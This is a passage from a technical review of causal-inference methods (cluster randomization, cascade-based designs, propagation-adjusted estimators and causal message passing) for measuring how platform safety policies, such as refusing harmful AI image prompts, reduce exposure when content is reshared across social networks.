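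The method handles a second kind of error, in which some friends matter more than others. Each friend's weight can range from zero to twice an equal share. With 10 friends, no friend can account for more than 20% of the influence, so the method does not cover a user who gets half of their harmful posts from one friend.

The third kind is influence from beyond direct friends, which causes the gap between −3 and −4. Schröder and colleagues give no formula for the limits here, so the analyst must supply $b^-$ and $b^+$, which can't be estimated from the experiment. The interval will miss the true value if the analyst sets them too close to 1, and will be too wide to be informative if they are very far apart. The bounds are most useful for finding how wrong the mapping would have to be to change the platform's decision.

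### Wrongly recorded networks

Schröder and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the network. A platform knows who follows whom, but people also see posts through group chats, search and links sent through other apps.

Missing links bias the estimated effect. Suppose the recorded friends supply only half of the 4 outputs that a user's friends make. Comparing users whose recorded friends all have the policy with users whose recorded friends all lack it then gives 5 − 7 = −2, because half of the unrecorded friends have the policy in both groups. False links, to accounts whose posts the user never sees, leave the expected result unchanged if independent coin flips assign the policy. But they make it harder to estimate, since adding five false friends makes it 32 times less likely that all of a user's recorded friends have the policy.

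Platforms often have several candidate networks, such as the list of followers and the record of private messages. Weinstein and Nevo (2023) developed an estimator that uses them together. It keeps only users who have the same label under every candidate network, and weights each by the probability of that happening:

$$\hat\mu(d)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\mathbf 1\{D_i^{(1)}=\dots=D_i^{(M)}=d\}\,Y_i}{\Pr(D_i^{(1)}=\dots=D_i^{(M)}=d)} .$$

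Here $D_i^{(m)}$ is user *i*'s label under network *m*. The estimator is unbiased if the label is correct under at least one of the *M* networks, and the analyst does not need to know which one. For labels such as "all friends treated", the method is equivalent to merging the networks, so that anyone who is a user's friend in any of them counts as a friend.

This protection sharply reduces the number of usable observations. Suppose a user has 10 friends in each of two networks and 5 of them appear in both. All 15 friends and the user must then have the policy, which happens with probability 1/65,536, compared with 1/2,048 for one network. Among a hundred million such users, the number with fully treated neighbourhoods falls from about 49,000 to about 1,500. The estimator also can't show when every candidate is wrong. If people forward the pictures mainly through an outside messaging app,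 neither network records those links, and the two networks can give nearly the same wrong estimate.

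## The third view: randomize clusters so that reshares stay in one arm

The first two views mostly keep the randomization of individual users and adjust the comparison afterwards. Both need users whose friends are nearly all in the same arm, and there are few of them when each user is assigned by a fair coin flip. Under the third view, the platform instead divides users into clusters of people who share a lot with each other, then randomly assigns each whole cluster to an arm. If most reshares pass between people in the same cluster, the plain difference in means already includes most of the spillover, and the analyst can assume less.

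In the running example, suppose 70% of the outputs that reach a user through friends come from the user's own cluster. That is 4.2 of the 6 outputs a week, and the other 1.8 come from outside. When a cluster gets the refusal policy, the 4.2 fall to 2.1. The 1.8 fall to 1.35 for users in both arms, because half of the outside sources have the policy.

| User | Own prompts | Same cluster | Other clusters | Total seen per week |
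|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 1 | 2.1 | 1.35 | 4.45 |
| Control | 2 | 4.2 | 1.35 | 7.55 |

The difference is −3.1, much closer to the true −4 than the −1 from user-level assignment. The missing 0.9 is the policy's effect through outputs reshared across clusters, which still cancels out of the difference.

Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014), in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks*, prove a general version of this result. Suppose that treating user *j* changes user *i*'s outcome by a fixed amount $B_{ij}$. The global effect and the expected differences in means are then

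$$\tau=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_j B_{ij},\qquad \tau_{\text{cluster}}=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_{j\in C(i)}B_{ij},\qquad \tau_{\text{user}}=\frac1n\sum_i B_{ii},$$

where $C(i)$ is user *i*'s cluster. If every $B_{ij}$ has the same sign, clustering can't make the bias worse, however badly the platform draws the clusters. But badly drawn clusters gain almost nothing, because in a large network nearly all pairs of users belong to different clusters.

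The condition about signs matters for safety policies. In the displacement example from the second view, refusals pushed some people to an outside model whose outputs reached users through strangers. The true effect was +1, but user-level assignment gives an estimate of −1, and clustering gives −3.1, which is further from the truth.

### How clusters produce fully treated neighbourhoods

*Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method to make the first view's weighting estimators usable. When users are randomized individually, someone with 100 friends has almost no chance of being treated along with all of them. When whole clusters are randomized, that probability is $p^k$, where *p* is the chance that a cluster is treated and *k* is the number of clusters that contain the user or a friend. With *p* = 1/2, the probability is 1/16 if the user and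 all 100 friends fall into four clusters, but only about one in a million if they fall into twenty.

Ugander and colleagues therefore want each user's friends to touch as few clusters as possible, and propose a procedure called 3-net clustering.

1. Pick any unmarked user as a centre, and mark that user and everyone within two steps.
2. Repeat until every user has a mark.
3. Assign each user to the nearest centre.

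Cluster centres are always at least three steps apart, which stops clusters from crowding around one user. Suppose everyone has the same number of friends and, after the first step, each further step out multiplies the number of people within reach by at most κ. Each neighbourhood then touches at most κ³ clusters, and the variance of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator grows only linearly with the number of friends, whereas under user-level assignment it grows exponentially. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) reports an experiment on X in Nigeria that used this procedure.

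The guarantee is more useful for networks that resemble a map than for social platforms. In the second view's network of a hundred million users, each step reached ten times as many people, so κ is about 10 and the guarantee limits each user to connections with about 1,000 clusters. But a user with 10 friends can't touch more than 11 clusters, so the guarantee adds nothing there. Large platforms generally use other clustering algorithms and check how well they work.

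### The price in variance

The clusters are now the units of the experiment, and a platform with a hundred million users may have only tens of thousands of them. If each cluster has *m* users and the outcomes of two users in the same cluster have correlation *r*, the variance of the difference in means rises by a factor of about $1+(m-1)r$. With 5,000 users per cluster and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is about 51, so the standard error is about seven times larger.

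The larger standard error from clustering can be well worth accepting. In the running example, clustering cuts the bias from 3 to 0.9. Even if the user-level test has a negligible standard error, clustering has the smaller mean squared error as long as its standard error is below about 2.9 outputs a week. The case for clustering is weaker when spillovers are small. *Causal clustering* derives a rule for the smallest spillover that justifies a clustered design. For yes-or-no outcomes on Facebook, that threshold was 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points.

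Eckles and colleagues compared the designs in simulated networks of 1,000 people who had about ten friends each and tended to copy them. Clustering reduced the root-mean-squared error by about 40% when friends formed tight local groups and influenced each other moderately. In some settings with weaker influence or looser groups, it left the error unchanged or increased it.

They also tried correcting for bias in the analysis by keeping only users who had at least three quarters of their friends in their own arm. This removed some bias, but with user-level assignment and weak influence, it made the error nearly five times as large. Su and Yan (2026), in *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, report a similar problem at LinkedIn, where the best-connected members have around 100,000 connections. Horvitz-Thompson intervals there were much wider than those from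 clustered tests.

### How much still leaks between clusters

Facebook's system for such tests runs a clustered experiment and a user-level one side by side by default. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of a new layout that hid most emojis behind an extra tap when users replied to Stories, the app's short-lived posts. Both designs showed that viewers sent about 24% fewer emoji replies, but their estimates differed for the emoji replies that people who posted stories received. The user-level test showed no clear change (+0.7%, ±2.4 points), while the clustered test showed a fall of 6.4% (±0.9 points).

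Each reply that one user sends is received by another, so a full rollout should cut replies received by roughly 24% too. The clustered test was clearly better, but it captured only about a quarter of the effect. Karrer and colleagues had expected it to fall short, because only about 40% of the links between users lay inside clusters.

An analyst can measure leakage and correct for it. Su and Yan study cases where the treatment changes what viewers see and the outcome is measured on the creators they watch. If viewers with the new version make up 80% of a treated creator's audience and 20% of a control creator's, they divide the estimate by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

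In the running example, 85% of the sources in a treated user's feed have the policy, against 15% for a control user, a gap of 0.7. Dividing the full −3.1 by 0.7 gives −4.4, which is too large, because resharing across clusters doesn't dilute the effect of a user's own prompts. A side-by-side design like Facebook's includes a user-level test, which isolates the −1 from users' own prompts. Dividing the remaining −2.1 by 0.7 gives −3, and adding back the −1 gives a total effect of −4.

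This correction assumes that effects are additive and reach only direct connections, as Su and Yan acknowledge. It also requires an up-to-date measure of leakage. In LinkedIn's job marketplace, the share of connections that crossed between arms rose from 6.65% when the company formed the clusters to 8.45% two weeks later.

LinkedIn also reduces leakage by removing accounts from the test. It first drops roughly the largest 0.1%, then repeatedly drops those that leak most and reassigns their audiences. On its feed, five rounds cut leakage from 30% to 17.5% and kept 83% of the creators who remained after the first cut. Su and Yan reweight the results to represent all creators, but reweighting can't reveal how the largest accounts respond if none are in the test. That would be a serious gap for a platform where harmful posts spread mainly from such accounts.

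### Kuaishou's sharing experiment

The Chinese video platform Kuaishou has tested this approach on a change meant to increase sharing. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a graph of the platform's monthly users. The weight of each link combines the five kinds of social tie that best predict sharing, because a follow alone is weak evidence of who sends videos to whom.

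They then adapted a standard algorithm called Louvain. It starts with every user in a separate cluster and keeps moving users to whichever neighbouring cluster most increases modularity, a measure of how much more link weight falls inside clusters than chance would put there. It then merges each cluster into a single point and repeats. Left alone, Louvain tends to build some enormous clusters, so Balanced Louvain subtracts a penalty for size. The score for moving user *i* to cluster *C* is

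$$S_i(C)=k_{i,C}-\frac{k_iK_C}{2m}-\alpha\,\bar k\,\max\Big(0,\frac{|C|-t}{t}\Big).$$

Here $k_{i,C}$ is the weight of the user's links into the cluster, $k_i$ is the weight of all the user's links, $K_C$ is the sum of $k_j$ over the cluster's members, *m* is the total link weight in the graph and $\bar k$ is the average of the $k_i$. The penalty starts at a cluster size of *t*, which is half the maximum, and α sets its strength. Kuaishou used α = 0.3 and a maximum of 250,000 users. If a cluster still exceeds the maximum at the end, the algorithm moves its least connected members into a new one.

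This produced 73,340 clusters from about 370 million users, an average of 5,045 users each. Of all shares on the platform, 44.7% stayed inside a cluster.

Limiting cluster size leaves fewer links inside clusters. In one city with 550,000 users, ordinary Louvain kept 54.8% of links inside clusters and Balanced Louvain kept 51.1%. Karrer and colleagues concluded from Facebook's data that uneven clusters are usually better, because they keep many more links inside for about the same precision. But they warn that estimates can go wrong when a few clusters hold a sizeable share of all users. Ordinary Louvain's largest cluster in that city had 109,296 people, a fifth of its users, so some limit was probably sensible.

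The sharing experiment changed how Kuaishou ranked videos and how it ordered the contacts in its sharing panel. Min and colleagues ran a clustered test and a user-level test on separate users at the same time.

| Outcome | User-level test | Clustered test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | +7.8% | +26.6% |
| Users who shared at all | +5.0% | +14.8% |
| Users who sent a message | +1.9% | +5.0% |
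| Seven-day retention | +0.05% | +0.13% |

Min and colleagues attribute the gap to reciprocity, because people who receive a video often send one back. The user-level test spreads these extra shares across both arms, so they largely cancel out.

They also report that 90.4% of shares stayed within one arm in the clustered test, against 49.7% in the user-level test. The 90.4% overstates the separation because it counts only shares between people in the test, which covered 2% of users. The 44.7% is the right figure to compare with the running example's 70%, and at 44.7% the running example would give −2.3.

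The 26.6% estimate is therefore probably still too low. If shares that leave a cluster have as much influence as those that stay, the correction from the previous section puts the full effect on sharing near 50%, though that is only a rough guess.

To recover some of the lost precision, Min and colleagues grouped the clusters into buckets and adjusted each bucket's outcome with a prediction based on earlier behaviour, much as in the first view. Their version of this adjustment is known as CUPAC. They trained the prediction model only on control buckets and never used it to predict a control bucket it had trained on. This safeguard reduced the false positive rate from 8.5% to 5.1%.

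Adjustment made the 95% interval for main-app retention on day 28 about a quarter as wide. The interval ran from −0.32% to 0.66% before adjustment and from 0.001% to 0.244% after. Adjustment does not correct for leakage, however, so a platform could still get a biased estimate, even with a narrow interval.

### When content travels further than one step

Even good clusters can fail when outputs are reshared many times. If 70% of reshares stay inside the cluster at every step, an output that has been reshared five times has only a 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% chance of having stayed inside throughout. If all 6 reshared outputs in the running example had been reshared five times, the clustered difference would be about −1.5, hardly better than the −1 from user-level assignment.

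In *Cascade-based Randomization for Inferring Causal Effects under Diffusion Interference*, Fatemi, Pouget-Abadie and Zheleva (2024) object that clusters built on friendships follow dense ties, and a chain of reshares may cross between them. They propose starting from the seeds, the people who begin each chain.

1. List the seeds and flip a coin for each.
2. Move to the seeds' friends. Assign each one to treatment with a probability equal to the treated share of their friends who already have an assignment. Someone with three treated friends and one control friend gets the treatment with probability 3/4.
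3. Continue outwards, one step at a time, until everyone connected to a seed has an assignment. During this process, alternate between the friends of treated users and the friends of control users, so that neither arm takes over. Flip a coin for people with no friends.
4. Optionally, leave out of the analysis people whose friends divide almost evenly between the arms.

They tested the design on eight real networks and two artificial ones. A random 10% of people were seeds, who started with the content. Everyone who had the content got one chance to pass it to each friend, with probability 5% if the sender was treated and 2% otherwise. Compared with one of the two standard clustering methods they tried, cascade-based randomization reduced the error by 63.7% in a network of scientific citations. The reductions were smaller in the networks most like a social platform: 21.5% for Facebook friendships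 and 14.7% for Twitter retweets.

In the Facebook network, the error at the end of the spread was 0.26 with user-level assignment, 0.24 with cluster-level assignment and 0.19 with the new design. The outcome is either 0 or 1, so an error of 0.19 is still large.

The comparison may also understate how well cluster randomization works. Fatemi and colleagues used as many clusters as seeds, or about ten people per cluster. People in the Facebook network had 44 friends on average, so most of their friends had to be in other clusters. Larger clusters would have contained more of the spread, but the estimates would have had somewhat higher variance.

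### Could prompts serve as seeds?

Fatemi and colleagues say that their method doesn't apply when the seeds are unknown and hard to infer. For most content, a platform can't tell in advance who will start a chain. It can do so more easily for its own assistant's outputs, because it can log every prompt and link each output to the person who asked for it.

But the platform learns this only when the prompt arrives, and it has to choose the seeds before the test begins. It could choose the people whose prompts produced harmful outputs last month. That would work if the same people keep making such requests, but in a sudden craze like the one around Grok, the list would probably miss most of the people who join in.

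Overlap between chains is harder to deal with. If a user sees 6 reshared outputs a week from six different people, and a separate coin flip assigns each of those people to an arm, all six end up in the same arm only 1 time in 32. Assigning the viewer to an arm then achieves little. The design works best when each group of viewers gets most of its harmful material from the same few sources.

Some seeds would also be missing from the logs, because people can upload pictures they made with another company's model. And when a recommendation algorithm shows a post to strangers, the design has no tie along which to pass an assignment.

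A refusal policy acts only on the prompt, so the platform could randomly allow or refuse each harmful request and count views of the allowed outputs and their reshares. With this design, it may not need to assign viewers to arms.

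## The fourth view: measure how outputs propagate

The second and third views both lose accuracy when outputs are reshared many times. The fourth view breaks a long chain of reshares into single steps, in each of which one person sees a post and passes it on. A platform can observe these steps for both treated and control users. If the analyst knows how the policy changes a typical step, they can calculate how far outputs would spread if everyone had the policy. The calculation doesn't require any user to have a fully treated neighbourhood, so a user with 500 friends poses no special problem. However, the analyst must assume that steps in the test resemble steps after a full rollout.

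Cheng and colleagues' method uses logs that trace each view to the share that caused it. Causal message passing needs only average outcomes over time, not these logs or a map of the network.

### Counting views by sender and by receiver

Cheng and colleagues distinguish views that happen because somebody shared the post from views that happen without a share, for example through search or the recommendation feed. After either kind of view, the viewer may share the post and so produce more views. They model this as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events. The model is equivalent to a set of family trees, where each view that happens without a share starts a tree and each share-driven view is the child of the view that led to it.

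Every share-driven view has exactly one sender and one receiver, so the total is the same whichever way the platform counts. Let *S* be the average number of share-driven views per user. Let *Y* be the number that come directly from sharing posts found without a share, and let *q* be the downstream sharing rate, the average number of further views that one share-driven view produces. Counting by receiver gives *S*, and counting by sender gives *Y* + *qS*. Therefore

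$$S=Y+qS,\qquad S=\frac{Y}{1-q}=Y\,(1+q+q^2+\dots).$$

The series adds up the rounds of resharing. If *q* is 0.5, each round is half the size of the one before, and the total is twice the first round.

In a test, the analyst calculates both quantities separately for each arm. For treated users, $Y_T$ is the average number of views that others make because a treated user shared something found without a share. To get $q_T$, the analyst counts the views that treated users produce by passing on what reached them through a share, and divides by the number of share-driven views they received. The estimated effect is

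$$\hat\tau=\frac{Y_T}{1-q_T}-\frac{Y_C}{1-q_C}.$$

Dividing by views received deals with interference. How much content reaches a treated user depends on everyone's assignment, but a user who receives half as much also passes on half as much, so the ratio stays the same. The estimate covers only views that come from sharing, so the analyst has to add any change in what users see from their own prompts.

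Suppose a policy makes people less willing to share. In the control arm, *Y* = 1.0 and *q* = 0.5, and in the treated arm, *Y* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.4. Half of the users have the policy, and treated and control users mix evenly. Each user then receives 1.64 share-driven views, the solution of *S* = 0.9 + 0.45*S*.

| | *Y* | *q* | Views if everyone were in this arm | Views received in the test | Views produced in the test |
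|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| Treated | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| Difference | | | −0.67 | 0 | −0.36 |

Comparing what the two arms receive shows no effect. Comparing what they produce gives −0.36, a little over half of the true effect of −0.67. The second estimate leaves out how lower sharing compounds from round to round once everybody has the policy.

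A platform may care more about how many people see any harmful output than about the number of views. Cheng and colleagues suggest roughly approximating the share of users with at least one share-driven view as $1-e^{-S}$, which falls from 86% to 74% in the example. The approximation treats views as rare events spread fairly evenly over users. In Cheng and colleagues' simulations, the resulting estimates were visibly biased, though less so than the alternatives.

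### Simulations and a real deployment

Cheng and colleagues simulated 2,000 posts and 50,000 users with an average of 50 friends each. They let sharing rates vary between users and between posts, although their consistency proof assumes that *q* is uniform within each arm. They compared their estimator with the difference in views produced, the same difference with one further round of resharing added, and cluster randomization. The table shows the mean squared error of each method. The scales differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

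| Simulated setting | Difference in means | With one further round | Cluster randomization | Propagation-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.0074 | 0.0034 | 0.0312 | 0.0031 |
| Receivers respond 2.5 times as strongly | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Network with three communities | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |
| Very strong spread, 5,000 users | 49.5 | 30.6 | 45.6 | 28.0 |

The new estimator was the best or nearly the best throughout. Clustering did slightly better when the network consisted of three communities, a case where the third view should work well.

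However, the default setting is a mild test because there was little amplification to correct. Under the published settings, a share-driven view by someone with an average number of friends led to only about 0.03 further views. When spread was very strong, all four methods had large errors and the new estimator's advantage shrank. The formula makes this likely because it divides by 1 − *q*. An error of 0.01 in *q* changes the estimated total by about 2% when *q* is 0.5 and by about 10% when *q* is 0.9.

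In the main simulations, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect between 94.4% and 95.8% of the time. The proof for these intervals covers only A/A tests, in which both arms get the same version. That is enough for testing whether a change has any effect, but the evidence that the intervals are accurate when there is an effect comes from the simulations.

A large social network, which the paper does not name, also uses the method. Cheng and colleagues first ran 200 A/A tests on a week of data, and the p-values were close to uniform, as they should be. They attribute the remaining deviation to a few users who share an enormous amount. They then evaluated a redesigned interface meant to encourage sharing.

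| Method | Estimated change in share-driven engagement | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | +0.293% | 0.123 |
| With one further round | +0.267% | 0.160 |
| Propagation-adjusted | +0.548% | 0.005 |

It makes sense that adding one round didn't increase the percentage, because with even mixing the extra round multiplies both arms by about the same factor. In the worked example, the relative difference between the arms is −20% with or without the extra round, while the true change is −33%.

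The third method found an effect that the simpler ones missed, and the platform launched the redesign based on that estimate. Cheng and colleagues report that a comparison of outcomes before and after the launch supports the decision, but they give no figures, so we don't know whether 0.548% is the right size for the effect.

### Applying the estimator to a safety change

The sharing model assumes that the treatment changes how much people share but not what they find without someone sharing it with them. AI labels shown to a random half of viewers fit this assumption reasonably well. A refusal policy doesn't, because it removes outputs before anyone can find them.

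How much this matters depends on how people come across outputs. In the running example, the only harmful outputs a user sees without a share are the 2 from their own prompts. Suppose each of these leads directly to 1.5 share-driven views and *q* is 0.5. Then *Y* is 3, and 3/(1 − 0.5) gives the 6 reshared outputs. Treated users make half as many outputs, so $Y_T$ is 1.5, and 1.5/(1 − 0.5) gives 3. The estimator therefore gives 3 − 6 = −3, which is correct. Adding the −1 from users' own prompts gives −4.

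Now suppose the recommendation feed also shows each user 4 harmful outputs a week made by strangers, and that each output found without a share leads directly to 0.5 share-driven views. *Y* is still 3, users still see 6 reshared outputs, and a full rollout still removes 3 of those. In the test, half of the strangers have the policy, so the feed shows 3 harmful outputs to each user in both arms. Treated users find 1 + 3 = 4 without a share and control users find 2 + 3 = 5, so $Y_T$ is 2 and $Y_C$ is 2.5. The estimator gives 4 − 5 = −1 instead of −3 because it corrects for resharing but not for the feed.

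To fix this, the analyst would have to start each family tree at the prompt. Let $M_a$ be the number of harmful outputs that a user makes under policy *a*, *v* the number of views each output gets without a share, and $b_a$ the number of share-driven views that each of those views produces directly. The average user then sees

$$M_a\,v\,\Big(1+\frac{b_a}{1-q_a}\Big)$$

harmful outputs. In the example with the feed, this is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 without the policy and 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 with it. The platform can estimate $M_a$ from the people who prompt and the sharing rates from the people who view. The harder quantity is *v*. If the feed has fewer harmful outputs to choose from, it may show each remaining one to more people, and a test with half of the users treated would understate this. A reach limit lowers *v* directly, so it needs the same new derivation.

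The consistency proof and the standard errors would also have to change. Both rely on users finding posts independently of each other, but when trees start at prompts, one refusal can remove thousands of views at once. The analyst would have to treat whole trees as the units of the experiment.

Differences in *q* between posts can cause errors even when the policy is a label. Suppose ordinary posts have a *q* of 0.2, while sensational ones have a *q* of 0.8 without a label and 0.4 with it. Each kind contributes 0.5 to *Y* in both arms. Labelling everything reduces share-driven views from 3.13 to 1.46 per user, an effect of −1.67. In a half-labelled test, the pooled rates are 0.6 for control users and 0.33 for treated users, which gives an estimate of only −1.0. Sensational posts spread less in the test than they would without any labels, so they get too little weight in the control arm's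 pooled rate. The analyst can avoid this error by estimating *q* separately for each kind of post, if the platform can tell them apart.

Cheng and colleagues argue that pooling over many users and posts dampens such differences, and their simulations support this when spread is weak. They also assume that chains die out, meaning that a view by any user, of any post, leads directly to less than one further view on average. An account with a million followers surely breaks this condition. The simulated networks probably broke it too, since their best-connected users had far more friends than average, but the estimator still did well. A craze like the one around Grok is more worrying, because if each view leads to more than one further view for a while, *q* exceeds 1 and the formula gives a negative number of views.

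Finally, the logs have to trace every view to its source, but people can take a screenshot or send a picture through another app. Suppose that in the worked example the logs miss a fifth of share-driven views at each step, along with everything that follows from them. Each *Y* and *q* then appears a fifth smaller, and the estimate is −0.39 instead of −0.67, a loss of about two fifths of the effect.

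Logs can also cause an error in the opposite direction. They record one sender for each view, but several friends may have sent the same picture. If the recorded sender hadn't shared it, the user might still have seen it from another friend, so the method would tend to overstate what a policy prevents.

### Causal message passing

A platform without reliable attribution logs can still measure how average outcomes change after it adjusts the share of users under the policy. Shirani and Bayati (2023) use these changes to estimate the global treatment effect in *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference*.

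In their model, each user's next outcome is a weighted sum of "messages" from all users. A message depends on the sender's current outcome and treatment, and the unknown weights represent the network. In a very large population the individual weights average out. In the version they use for estimation, the average outcome $\nu_t$ in period *t* then follows

$$\nu_{t+1}=\delta+\xi\,\nu_t+\lambda\,\pi+\gamma\,\pi\,\nu_t,$$

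where $\pi$ is the share of users with the policy. Here $\delta$ is a baseline, $\xi$ is the part of one period's average that carries over to the next, $\lambda$ is the effect of treatment, and $\gamma$ lets treatment change the carry-over.

While $\pi$ stays fixed, this is a straight line that relates each period's average to the previous one. Its intercept is $a=\delta+\lambda\pi$ and its slope is $b=\xi+\gamma\pi$. One treatment share can't separate the four coefficients, so the platform runs two stages with different shares and fits a line to each. The treatment coefficients are

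$$\lambda=\frac{a_2-a_1}{\pi_2-\pi_1},\qquad \gamma=\frac{b_2-b_1}{\pi_2-\pi_1},$$

and the other two follow. The analyst then runs the recursion forward with $\pi=1$ and with $\pi=0$, and subtracts.

In the running example, suppose half of each week's average carries over to the next, so that $\nu_{t+1}=4+0.5\nu_t-2\pi$. The average starts at 8. With 20% of users treated, it falls to 7.6, then 7.4, and levels off at 7.2. With 50% treated, it levels off at 6. The fitted lines have the same slope, 0.5, and intercepts of 3.6 and 3.0, so $\lambda$ is (3.0 − 3.6)/(0.5 − 0.2) = −2. The recursion settles at 4 with everyone treated and at 8 with no one treated, so the estimated effect is −4, which equals the true effect.

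This calculation never compares treated users with control users, so like any before-and-after comparison, it can mistake other changes over time for the policy's effect. If a fading craze lowers the second intercept from 3.0 to 2.4, the estimated effect doubles to −8. Later versions of the method reduce this problem by splitting the population into groups with different treated shares in the same period.

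Shirani and Bayati tested the two-stage method on simulated networks where the true total effect was 10 and the direct effect 1. Its estimates came close to 10 without using the network, while the difference in means fell well short, even with cluster randomization. They then placed simulated outcomes on a real Facebook network of 4,039 people and 88,234 friendships. Some people had far more friends than others, and the estimates were slightly biased. A weekly cycle in a simulated system of computer servers did little harm to the estimates, presumably because the cycle repeated within each stage.

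A steady trend is more damaging. *On Evolution-Based Models for Experimentation Under Interference* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) shows this with simulated voters whose interest in voting rose by itself as election day approached, while the share who received a message rose from zero to 80%. Causal message passing overestimated the weak effect of a purely informational message. It did better with a stronger message that also showed what other people were doing. The paper also names settings in which the approach fails with any estimator, such as a threshold effect, where two stages below the threshold can't reveal what happens above it.

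### A comparison on real experiments

Nobody knows the true global effect in a real experiment. In *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments*, Tan, Shirani and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the method with one that uses the observed network. They reanalysed two experiments in a service business, one with about 7,000 units and the other with about 4,000. The units, such as drivers, affect each other by serving the same customers. For confidentiality reasons, they could publish only the sign of each estimate and whether it was statistically significant.

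| Experiment and measure | Ignoring interference | Using the network | Causal message passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | positive* | negative | negative* |
| A, second | positive | negative | negative* |
| A, main | negative | positive* | positive* |
| B, first | positive | positive | positive* |
| B, second | positive* | positive | positive |
| B, main | positive | negative | negative |

An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level. The two methods that allow for interference give the same sign in all six rows and match on significance in three. On the main measure in experiment A, where an increase meant a worse result, both showed significant harm that the standard analysis would have missed.

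This evidence is encouraging but limited. The network-based estimate was significant in only one of the six rows, so in the other five the new method matched the sign of an estimate that could be noise. Matching signs also don't show whether the sizes agreed, and a platform needs the size to weigh prevented harm against refused requests. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that two experiments are few and that neither method gives the true effect. However, the networks had few links per unit, which makes this a harder test for a method whose theory assumes that everybody influences everybody.

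### Effects on humans among AI accounts

Safety policies are meant to protect people, but many accounts on a social platform may belong to AI agents, which can also reshare harmful outputs. An average over all accounts can hide the effect on people, and the platform often can't tell which accounts are human. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) extends causal message passing to this situation.

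They assume that a classifier gives each account a probability of being human. This says little about one account, but averaging the probabilities over a large group gives the share of humans in it, $h_g$. If $\pi_{g,t}$ is the treated share of group *g* and $\pi_t$ that of the whole platform, the group's average outcome is

$$\nu_{g,t}=\delta_H h_g+\delta_A(1-h_g)+\big[\tau_H h_g+\tau_A(1-h_g)\big]\pi_{g,t}+\alpha\pi_t+\beta\nu_{t-1}+\gamma\pi_t\nu_{t-1}.$$

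The $\delta$ terms are the baselines for humans and AI accounts, and the $\tau$ terms are the direct effects of treatment on each. The last three terms describe influence from the rest of the platform.

1. Sort accounts into a few bands by their probability of being human. Within each band, form groups that differ in how long their members had the treatment.
2. Calculate each group's average outcome, treated share and human share in every period, and fit the equation to all groups together.
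3. Run the fitted equation forward with everyone treated and with no one treated. Set $h_g=1$ to get the outcome for humans, but let the platform's average evolve with its actual mix of accounts.

The groups must include at least two human shares, each combined with at least two treated shares. The platform must also vary the overall treated share over time.

The equation appears to contain a mistake. Overman and colleagues let humans and AI accounts respond differently to the rest of the platform, so the last three coefficients should depend on the group's human share, $h_g$. The published equation instead uses the human share of the whole platform, which makes these coefficients the same for every group. It is therefore correct only if humans and AI accounts are equally open to influence on average. Letting the coefficients vary with $h_g$ would fix this but add three more to estimate.

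To test the method, they simulated a dating site with 200 users, half humans and half bots, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was instructed to make the humans optimistic and the bots cynical. In each round, a user saw four discussion threads and could reply to, like or skip each one. The treatment replaced one thread with a story about a couple who had met on the site. After four rounds without treatment, 20%, 50% and then 80% of users received the story, for four rounds each. They obtained the true effects from separate runs in which everyone or no one received the story.

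The story raised the number of threads engaged with by 0.505 for humans and lowered it by 0.418 for bots, so the average effect was only 0.043. Ordinary causal message passing estimated 0.022, which is close to the average but doesn't measure the effect on humans. Comparing treated and untreated users among the likely humans gave −0.028. This suggests that most of the effect on humans came through earlier rounds or other people's replies, which a comparison within one round cannot detect.

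The new method estimated 0.605, 0.475 and 0.389 with classifiers of increasing quality. All three estimates are far closer to 0.505 than those from the alternatives, but oddly, the best classifier did worse than the middle one. Overman and colleagues suggest that a sharper classifier leaves less variation between groups to learn from.

The estimates may also have fallen as the classifiers improved because the simulated scores were not true probabilities. With the weakest classifier, an account that scored 0.7 was human about 97% of the time. A group that the method took to be 70% human was therefore almost entirely human, and projecting from there to an all-human group would overshoot. Better classifiers reduce this error. If so, the good result in the middle may be partly due to two errors that cancelled out. A platform should check that its scores match the actual share of humans before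 relying on them.

The opposite reactions of humans and bots also came from the instructions. The simulation shows that the method can separate such effects, but we don't know how common they are on real platforms.

### Networks with highly connected accounts

The theory behind causal message passing assumes a dense network in which everyone influences everyone a little. In the original model, the influence weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu/N$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$, where *N* is the number of users. With a hundred million users, a typical weight is about one ten-thousandth of $\sigma$, so no account has a large influence on anybody. Nearly half of all influences are negative.

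On social platforms, by contrast, most pairs of users have no contact, and some accounts reach millions. In the variant of the running example where one account supplies all 6 reshared outputs, knowing the share of users with the policy barely helps predict the average outcome.

Shirani and Bayati reply that they assume a normal distribution mainly for convenience. In related mathematical problems, the same kind of recursion holds for many other distributions of independent weights. Their method also worked in simulations on networks where people had only three to eight friends on average. This answers the objection about sparse networks better than the one about large accounts, because the mathematical results require limits on the size of individual weights. Shirani and Bayati also expect strongly clustered networks to need a modified recursion.

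Shirani and Bayati (2025) propose handling large accounts by tracking the treatment of each known influencer individually and summarizing everyone else by the share who are treated. The recursion then has a separate term for each influencer, but Shirani and Bayati leave open how to estimate these terms in practice. A platform with a thousand influential accounts and a dozen weekly averages would have far more coefficients than data points. It would have to limit the list to a handful of accounts and switch each of them in and out of the policy several times.

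## Does influence fade with network distance?

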